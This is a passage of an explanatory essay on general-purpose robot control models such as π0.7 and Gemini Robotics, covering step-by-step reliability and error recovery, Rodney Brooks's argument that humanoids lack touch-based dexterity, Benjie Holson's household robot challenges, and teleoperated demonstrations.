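The researchers asked ten of their most experienced remote operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, to fold shirts with the same robot arms for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. When partial progress counted, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

The comparison is a fair test of transfer, but it overstates how well π0.7 compares with human workers. Folding a shirt with a pair of remote-controlled grippers is awkward, and almost any adult could do it more reliably by hand. The operators would also have improved with practice, while π0.7 would not improve unless someone trained it again.

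The model had also learned other tasks from these same arms, so only the combination of body and task was new. DeepMind's smallest model usually needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt to a completely new two-armed robot, according to Parada. That is far less than training from scratch requires, but a person using a litter-grabber for the first time needs only a few tries.

The robots in the π0.7 experiments handled objects only with two-fingered grippers. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 74% to 90% of trials with grippers, depending on the type of task. With its most dexterous humanoid hands, it succeeded in only 32% to 44% of trials on four of the five tasks listed by Innovation Post. The tasks were different, so the hands may not explain the whole gap. Brooks thinks the difficulty is fundamental, because the models learn mostly from images and not from touch.

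### A job of fifty steps

A robot that succeeds at most things may still be of little use for long jobs. Suppose that making dinner takes 50 steps, such as opening a drawer or picking up a knife, and that the robot must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it completes $n$ steps with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

If each of the $n = 50$ steps in making dinner independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$, the robot completes them all with probability $P \approx 0.61$. It therefore fails to make dinner properly about two nights in five.

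People make small mistakes too. A cook who drops a spoon picks it up and carries on, losing a few seconds but still making the dinner. The table shows what happens if the robot can also detect a failed step and retry it once.

| Success at each step | No second attempts | Notices half its failures | Notices every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6% | 61% |
| 96% | 13% | 35% | 92% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 99.5% |
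| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds at 96% of steps and notices every failure finishes the job far more often than one that succeeds at 99% and notices none. This is an important reason ordinary workers are much more dependable than the success rates of their individual movements suggest.

Robots have started to recover from their own mistakes. Apollo 2 filled gaps in the trays on its own, though DeepMind told Infobae's readers little about how it recovered from mistakes. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can track whether a task is going well, but not very precisely. According to Innovation Post, it correctly identified which fifth of a task had been reached only 57.4% of the time. It was better at recognising when an action should end, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of about a second. Some failures, such as a broken egg, can't be fixed by trying again.

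The formula is only a rough guide because failures are rarely independent. Suppose a robot making dinner completes 49 of the 50 steps but always fails to open one particular drawer. Its success rate per step is 98%, but it never finishes the task. Fixing that one step would make it completely reliable. If its failures had many different causes, engineers would face the long-tail problem again and have to fix each cause.

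This is why a robot with wide but unreliable competence is so different from a human worker. Suppose a household robot attempts 30 chores a day and succeeds at 70% of them, the middle of the range for π0.7's new tasks. It leaves nine undone or done badly, and its owner has to check all 30 to find out which. A human cleaner who could do only 20 of the chores, but did them properly and told the owner which ten were left, would be much more helpful.

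Supervising a robot can also take more staff time than its failure rate suggests. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot using a Physical Intelligence model worked autonomously 92% of the time. At that rate, it would need help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If nobody could predict when, someone would have to be available for the whole shift, although one person could perhaps look after several robots.

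UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said it would be difficult to eliminate the remaining 4% failure rate in the Mercedes task. Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% would mean preventing 39 of every 40 failures. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks.

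The π0.7 results suggest that this trade-off isn't always severe. At making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, the general model roughly matched separate models that Physical Intelligence had specialised for each task by reinforcement learning, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster. But its training data included recordings of those specialists at work, so the company had to make them first. The general model also did much worse when trained without recordings of earlier models' attempts. On new tasks, where there is no specialist to learn from, its success rate drops to 60–80%.

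### Compared with driving systems

Robot models accept a much wider range of goals than driving systems do. A robotaxi only drives, but π0.7 can wipe headphones, fold a towel or put the dishes in the bin on request. Of the five properties that distinguish narrow systems from general ones, this is the one on which robot models differ most from driving systems. The grade is still "medium" because, although users can ask for anything, new requests fail too often and the successful ones mostly involve moving objects for a few minutes at a time.

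The models learn little after training. Memory helps them during a task, and a system Physical Intelligence announced in March can keep track of tasks longer than ten minutes. But remembering which cupboard is already clean is different from learning a new skill. Coaching comes closer, since a person with no robotics training could supply the words that teach the robot to use an air fryer. No driving system in commercial use learns a new kind of job that way. Coaching lifts the grade above zero, but the grade stays low because engineers still had to train the planner on those words before the robot could work alone.

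Transfer is the strongest argument for calling these models a step towards generality. A driving network can apply what it learned in one city to another, but π0.7 also transfers skills between tasks and between quite different arms, and combines them in ways its developers did not record. Chollet would probably count some of this as more than local generalisation, but it falls well short of what he calls extreme generalisation, because all the tasks involve handling objects and many resemble ones in the training data.

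Self-driving cars are far more reliable than robots run by general control models, partly because their makers concentrated on one job. Waymo's cars complete hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week on public roads, with occasional remote help. No robot control model has a comparable record on any household chore.

These results also do not show whether robots contribute to general intelligence outside robotics. RT-2 recognised Taylor Swift, and π0.7 understood "an object I would use to eat soup", because they started from models that had learned from the internet. For robots to be a route to AGI, what they learn by handling objects would have to make a model better at other tasks. In Xiaomi's experiment with mixed training data, adding robot data alone did not even help with driving.

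## Brooks's argument that today's humanoids will not become dexterous

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars investors are spending on training will not make today's humanoids dexterous. Google DeepMind's robots succeed far less often with humanlike hands than with simple grippers, and Brooks doesn't expect humanoids to overcome this problem for at least a decade.

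Brooks argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle objects as people do. He says companies are training them largely on video of people's movements, which doesn't record the touch and force that human dexterity depends on. He also thinks people misunderstand why end-to-end learning worked for speech, images and text. In each case engineers had already found a good way to prepare the data, and nobody has done that for touch.

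### The business case for humanlike hands

The head of the humanoid maker Figure describes a choice between millions of types of specialised robot and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. Musk has said that Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue. Both men need a robot that can take over a person's job without anyone rearranging the work, and most manual jobs require good hands.

Researchers have been trying to build dexterous robot hands for over 60 years. In 1961, Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm picking up and stacking blocks. The most common robot hand today still has two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and suction cups are the main alternative. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

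A humanoid with poor hands might still sell. Apptronik's Apollo 2 has sorted brackets at Mercedes-Benz plants, and a slow robot that worked all night could be worth its price. But a customer who needs only one such job done could buy a specialised machine. Brooks's premise therefore applies to the plan for one robot that does everything, but less clearly to every humanoid on the market.

Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question. His company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take over most human jobs within two years.

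### What a video leaves out

When Brooks wrote the essay, Tesla and Figure had both said they would teach their robots from video. Jacobs reports in *Tesla's Austin Gigafactory becomes a training site for Optimus robots* that Tesla's workers in Fremont wore helmets with several cameras while they sorted car parts or managed conveyor belts. Tesla had previously used motion-capture suits and teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, but the cameras produced more data with less effort.

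Such a video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so a hand holding an egg safely may look the same as one about to crush it.

Brooks supports his argument with research on human touch. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

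The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings respond to gentle indentation, which helps people feel shape and texture. Others pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force.

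The match videos are less convincing than they first appear. A roboticist who signed his comment on the essay "Oliver" pointed out that the woman needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without touch, though she had relied on it all her life. He was sure that with practice she would do about as well as before. His laboratory has a robot hand that can manipulate objects for long periods without sensors, because its soft material adapts to what it holds. He still agrees with Brooks about humanoids.

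Another commenter brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people and would not be dexterous enough for factory work or nursing. Without touch, for example, nobody can reach into a bag and pick out the right object from several by feel.

These cases suggest that touch is essential for some manual tasks and only helpful for others, which is compatible with Brooks's claim. When a reader proposed replacing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, Brooks said he wasn't arguing against any of them. He objects to the idea that ordinary cameras are enough.

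### Touch sensors and force data

Tesla now seems to be moving away from relying on cameras alone. Infobae's *¿Dónde hay una Coca-Cola?* (2026) reports that the third-generation Optimus has pressure sensors in its fingertips and 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) in each hand, compared with 11 in earlier designs. If Tesla records these pressures while robots practise in its planned Optimus Academy, and trains its models on the recordings, the models will have some of the data that Brooks said was missing.

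Musk has partly conceded the point about hands. In October 2026 he called the fine motor skills of a general-purpose humanoid "shockingly difficult" to get right, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. He said one of the hardest things is combining precision with force, as in driving a small self-tapping screw into wood. He also said it is hard to make touch sensors soft enough to deform that don't break after a few thousand cycles. A worker who picks something up every ten seconds does so 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, so a sensor that broke after a few thousand cycles might last only a day or two.

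The results for DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 fit Musk's description. The model was far worse at screwing in a light bulb than at unscrewing one. Screwing one in requires the robot to line up the thread and turn the bulb with the right force.

Some university researchers are trying to record touch along with movement. Brooks's example is a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers control the robot's, and the wearer can feel some of the forces on the robot's joints. Sensors on the robot hand record each contact. Brooks considers this better than video, but still far from recording everything a person feels.

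### Whether touch needs special preparation

Before a speech recogniser learns from a microphone's signal, software usually cuts the signal into frames, each perhaps 25 milliseconds long, and measures the strength of different frequencies in each frame. Brooks traces such methods to telephone engineers, who had to compress calls while keeping them intelligible. Image recognition advanced rapidly with convolutional networks, which can recognise a cat in any part of a picture without learning each position separately. Kunihiko Fukushima based their design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text that another program has divided into tokens.

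Brooks calls these preparations "front ends". Engineers could build them because people had long been able to record sounds, pictures and words and reproduce them elsewhere. Nobody can yet record a touch and play it back to another person. Brooks therefore thinks it is probably an expensive mistake to expect a network to learn dexterity before researchers understand what touch consists of.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the history of AI. In his 2019 post *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs, and that general methods using more computing power kept outperforming those programs. If he is right, humanoid companies should collect as much data as possible and train networks to learn what matters from it. Brooks responded six days later with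 *A Better Lesson*, in which he pointed out how much human design the successful systems still contained.

Brooks's three examples don't settle this dispute, because the front ends may have been convenient but not necessary. Brooks himself says that software chooses a language model's tokens from the statistics of a large body of text, so people contribute little to that step. Many newer vision models have dropped convolution and learn much of what it provided from data.

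But Sutton's lesson doesn't justify training on video alone, because more computing power can't recover how hard a hand pressed if the recording contains no trace of it. A network might still infer something about the force from the way a sponge or a fingertip flattens.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) emphasizes missing data. People don't post instructions online for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how but can't explain it well. If this is the main problem, robot designers need many more recordings of physical work, perhaps including touch, but may not need a special front end.

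### Plans and policies

Brooks also thinks that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. A robot's policy maps what it senses directly to an action, but he suspects that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Someone lighting a match might plan to pinch it, turn it and strike it, starting each step when they feel that the last one has worked.

With its separate planner, π0.7 already does something similar, but it has no touch data to tell it that a step is complete.

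In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he was confident about both of these criticisms, at least for the next ten years. He said a third criticism, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether, "may not hold up". He still sees a place for ordinary engineering, and told one reader that steam engines didn't need to learn how to move because people designed them to.

### Situated and embodied machines

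Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished between situated and embodied robots. A situated robot responds directly to its current surroundings, without relying on an abstract description of them. An embodied robot has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. His January post gives an example of each combination of these two properties.

| Example | Situated? | Embodied? |
|---|---|---|
| A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No |
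| A robot that someone throws into the air, which senses only its own motion and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning | No | Yes |
| A robot with a face and a voice that responds suitably to what a person says and does | Yes | Not really |
| A warehouse robot that avoids people and moves at a light push on its handle, however heavy its load | Yes | Yes |

The warehouse robot is Robust.AI's own product, Carter.

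Infobae reports that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, asked an Optimus where he could get a Coca-Cola, and it offered to take him to the kitchen to look. The conversation required only situated abilities. To take a can out of the fridge and hand it to him, the robot would also have needed to control the forces between its body and the door, the can and Benioff's hand.

Brooks thinks current training ignores these forces or tries to cancel them out. In what he calls the most important sentence of the post, he says this reduces robots to "characters in video games". His criticism applies to robots that learn from human video or in a crude simulator, but it applies less to robots that practise in the real world, where a heavy pan pulls the arm down. Even a policy that receives only joint positions can detect that the arm has sagged.

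Brooks accepts that good mechanical design can reduce the need for embodied control. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it lifts, so once the software has chosen a cup and where to place it, it has little left to control. He thinks visual data alone may be enough to train a gripper like this. Oliver's soft hand suggests that it could also be enough for some hands with fingers, which would weaken the case against learning from video.

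### Holson's household challenges

In the essay, Brooks cites a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as an Olympics for humanoid robots. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson warned that robots' success at folding laundry doesn't mean they can do anything else, because this task suits current methods unusually well. A robot can fold a towel by opening and closing its grippers, can see whether it is holding the cloth, and can be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the result. Holson chose tasks that require more than folding a towel does.

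In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had done most of the tasks. The company trained its π0.6 model further on each one, usually with less than nine hours of data. The table shows the hardest task its robots completed in each event, and what was still unclaimed when Holson announced a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

| Event | Hardest task completed | Still unclaimed |
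|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Silver: a similar door that opens by pushing |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | Gold: hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Gold: use a key | The same task with one hand, starting with the key in it |
| Fingertips | Silver: use a dog-waste bag | Gold: peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet hands | Gold: wash a greasy pan | None |

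Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 of the 15 tasks as complete. Holson says robots completed nearly all of them within three months, about 15 months sooner than he expected.

The robots had simple grippers and probably no touch sensors, since even the later π0.7 doesn't use them, yet they could spread peanut butter with a knife, which requires careful control of force. Robots seem able to do more housework with vision alone than Brooks suggests. But the results don't support training on human video, because Physical Intelligence relies heavily on recordings of robots.

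The robots were also unreliable, completing the tasks in 52% of attempts on average and making 72% progress on average. Physical Intelligence says it had not done everything it could to raise these figures. A version that started from an ordinary vision-language model, with no earlier training on robot data, never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. Training on other robot tasks therefore helped greatly with the new ones, but the model still needed hours of examples for each.

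The unclaimed tasks give Brooks's argument some support, since several of them require dexterous fingers. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. A two-armed robot can turn a key around by passing it between its grippers, but a person can do it with the fingers of one hand.

Holson's second round has harder tasks, including separating an egg yolk with the shell, sorting five playing cards while holding them, and putting on a duvet cover. Robots get ten times as long as a person would need. He also added a ketchup spill that the robot must remove completely, because some readers had complained that robots in the first round waved the sponge about without cleaning much. He says today's robots have the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer.

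Physical Intelligence measured its own success rates. The American standards institute NIST and others planned robotics challenges for a conference in California on 6–9 December 2026, according to the robotics newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. These challenges may provide a more independent comparison.

### Who controls the robots in demonstrations

In January Brooks claimed that humanoid companies release videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that a human controls the robot in every in-person demonstration. The claim about in-person demonstrations is hard to verify for a whole industry, but Tesla's record gives it some support.

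Remote operators controlled robots at Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, according to BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* reports that a person also controlled an Optimus that handed out packets of snacks at a robotics conference in Austin in November 2026.

The cause of a fall in Miami in December 2025 is less clear. An Optimus handing out water bottles knocked some over, raised its hands towards its face and toppled backwards. Some viewers thought that a remote operator had just taken off a headset. BGR reported that neither Tesla nor Musk had commented, so this explanation remains a guess.

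Musk is as dismissive of other companies' demonstrations as Brooks is. He said in October that a real test would be whether a robot could cope with something it had never seen.

Teleoperation can still help locate a robot's weaknesses. If an operator can make the robot hand out snacks but the robot can't do it alone, the weakness is in its policy, since its hands are good enough for the job. Operators usually get little or no touch feedback from the robot, so their successes also show which tasks a person can do mostly by sight. If a skilled operator fails too, the fault may lie in the hands, sensors or controls. π0.7 folded shirts about as reliably as experienced operators using the same arms, so the policy was no longer clearly the weak point for that task.

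### Dishes by 2028, hands by 2036

Brooks formally predicts that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Because he gives no measure, he could claim to be right even after a great deal of progress. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. The two predictions are compatible only if such hands arrive late in that period or are still much worse than human ones.

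Brooks wrote in the September essay that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, a claim that is easier to test. Apollo 2's work for Mercedes-Benz could disprove this much sooner if it becomes profitable.

In his 2036 prediction, Brooks also says that walking humanoids will remain unsafe near people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass, so it can do far more damage when it falls. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, which is too far away for it to help an elderly person out of bed, however dexterous its hands are.

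Musk has given a much earlier date for one household job. On 18 November 2026 he said that Optimus would be able to deal with dirty dishes in about 12 to 18 months, or roughly between November 2027 and May 2028. Mancini reports in *Elon Musk Says ‘Pretty Much Everyone’s Going to Want One’* that he described the whole job as picking up a plate with food on it, wiping it, washing it, drying it and putting it away safely. He said no humanoid could do this yet. His forecast did not include a date for selling Optimus to households.

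Dishes are a good test of Brooks's argument because wet plates are slippery and break. A high success rate in unfamiliar kitchens, with breakages counted, would be impressive, while a video of one clean plate would show very little. If Tesla's Optimus succeeded after learning from video and using only its cameras, Brooks would be wrong about the data robots need. If it relied on fingertip sensors and long practice, he would have been too pessimistic about the date but right about what the robots lacked. A failure would be harder to interpret, because weak motors or poor planning could cause it as easily as a lack of touch.

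Brooks has kept to his view during 2026. In July he complained of "humanoid theater", in which robots perform on film sets made to look like homes, with wide clear paths and no people around. His experience with real homes comes from iRobot, which he co-founded and which has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

If Brooks is right that today's humanoids won't become dexterous, they will be much less useful than Musk expects, but their intelligence won't necessarily be narrow. A robot could understand a kitchen perfectly and still be too clumsy to handle plates reliably. Brooks used Stenger's case to argue that a person without touch can't do every manual job, but she also works as a law clerk, so lacking touch hasn't prevented her from doing demanding mental work.

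A robot's poor dexterity would be stronger evidence about its intelligence if intelligence depended on bodily experience. Brooks argued for a view of this kind in papers such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). One of his reasons, which resembled Moravec's explanation of his own paradox, was that abstract reasoning evolved very late. Brooks concluded that it might be fairly simple to add once a creature could cope with the world.

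Brooks also objected to the way AI researchers described the world to their programs. A researcher who tells a program that a room contains a chair and a banana has already done what he considered the hard part, deciding what matters in the scene. The word "chair" also means something to the researcher, but nothing connects the word in the program to actual chairs, whereas a robot that senses and acts has to deal with the chair itself.

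In 1948, Alan Turing wrote that a sure way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside. He decided that this was too difficult with the technology of the time.

The obvious objection is that language models learned to write and answer questions from text, without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need. Brooks acknowledges this in his essay and says the change was "head spinning" for most researchers, including him. Today's best models can also solve research-level mathematics problems, so whatever they miss by having no body doesn't prevent very high-level abstract reasoning.

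One reader of the essay used the success of language models to challenge Brooks's argument about touch. Sceptics had been wrong to say that a machine couldn't master language without access to the things that words refer to, so perhaps a robot could become dexterous from enough video without a sense of touch. But the reader also noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and that no collection of data on dexterity comes close to that size.

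In his January post, Brooks says that language models make things up because they have learned which words are likely to come next rather than facts about the world. He expects companies to surround the models with other software that checks and restricts what they say, and he praises coding assistants as an example of how well this can work. He does not propose giving the models bodies to solve the problem.

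The objection is limited because language models learn from text written by people with bodies. They learn that wet plates are slippery, for example, from people who have dropped them. Language models therefore show that a machine can reason well without its own body, but not that it could have learned as much without people's bodily experience.
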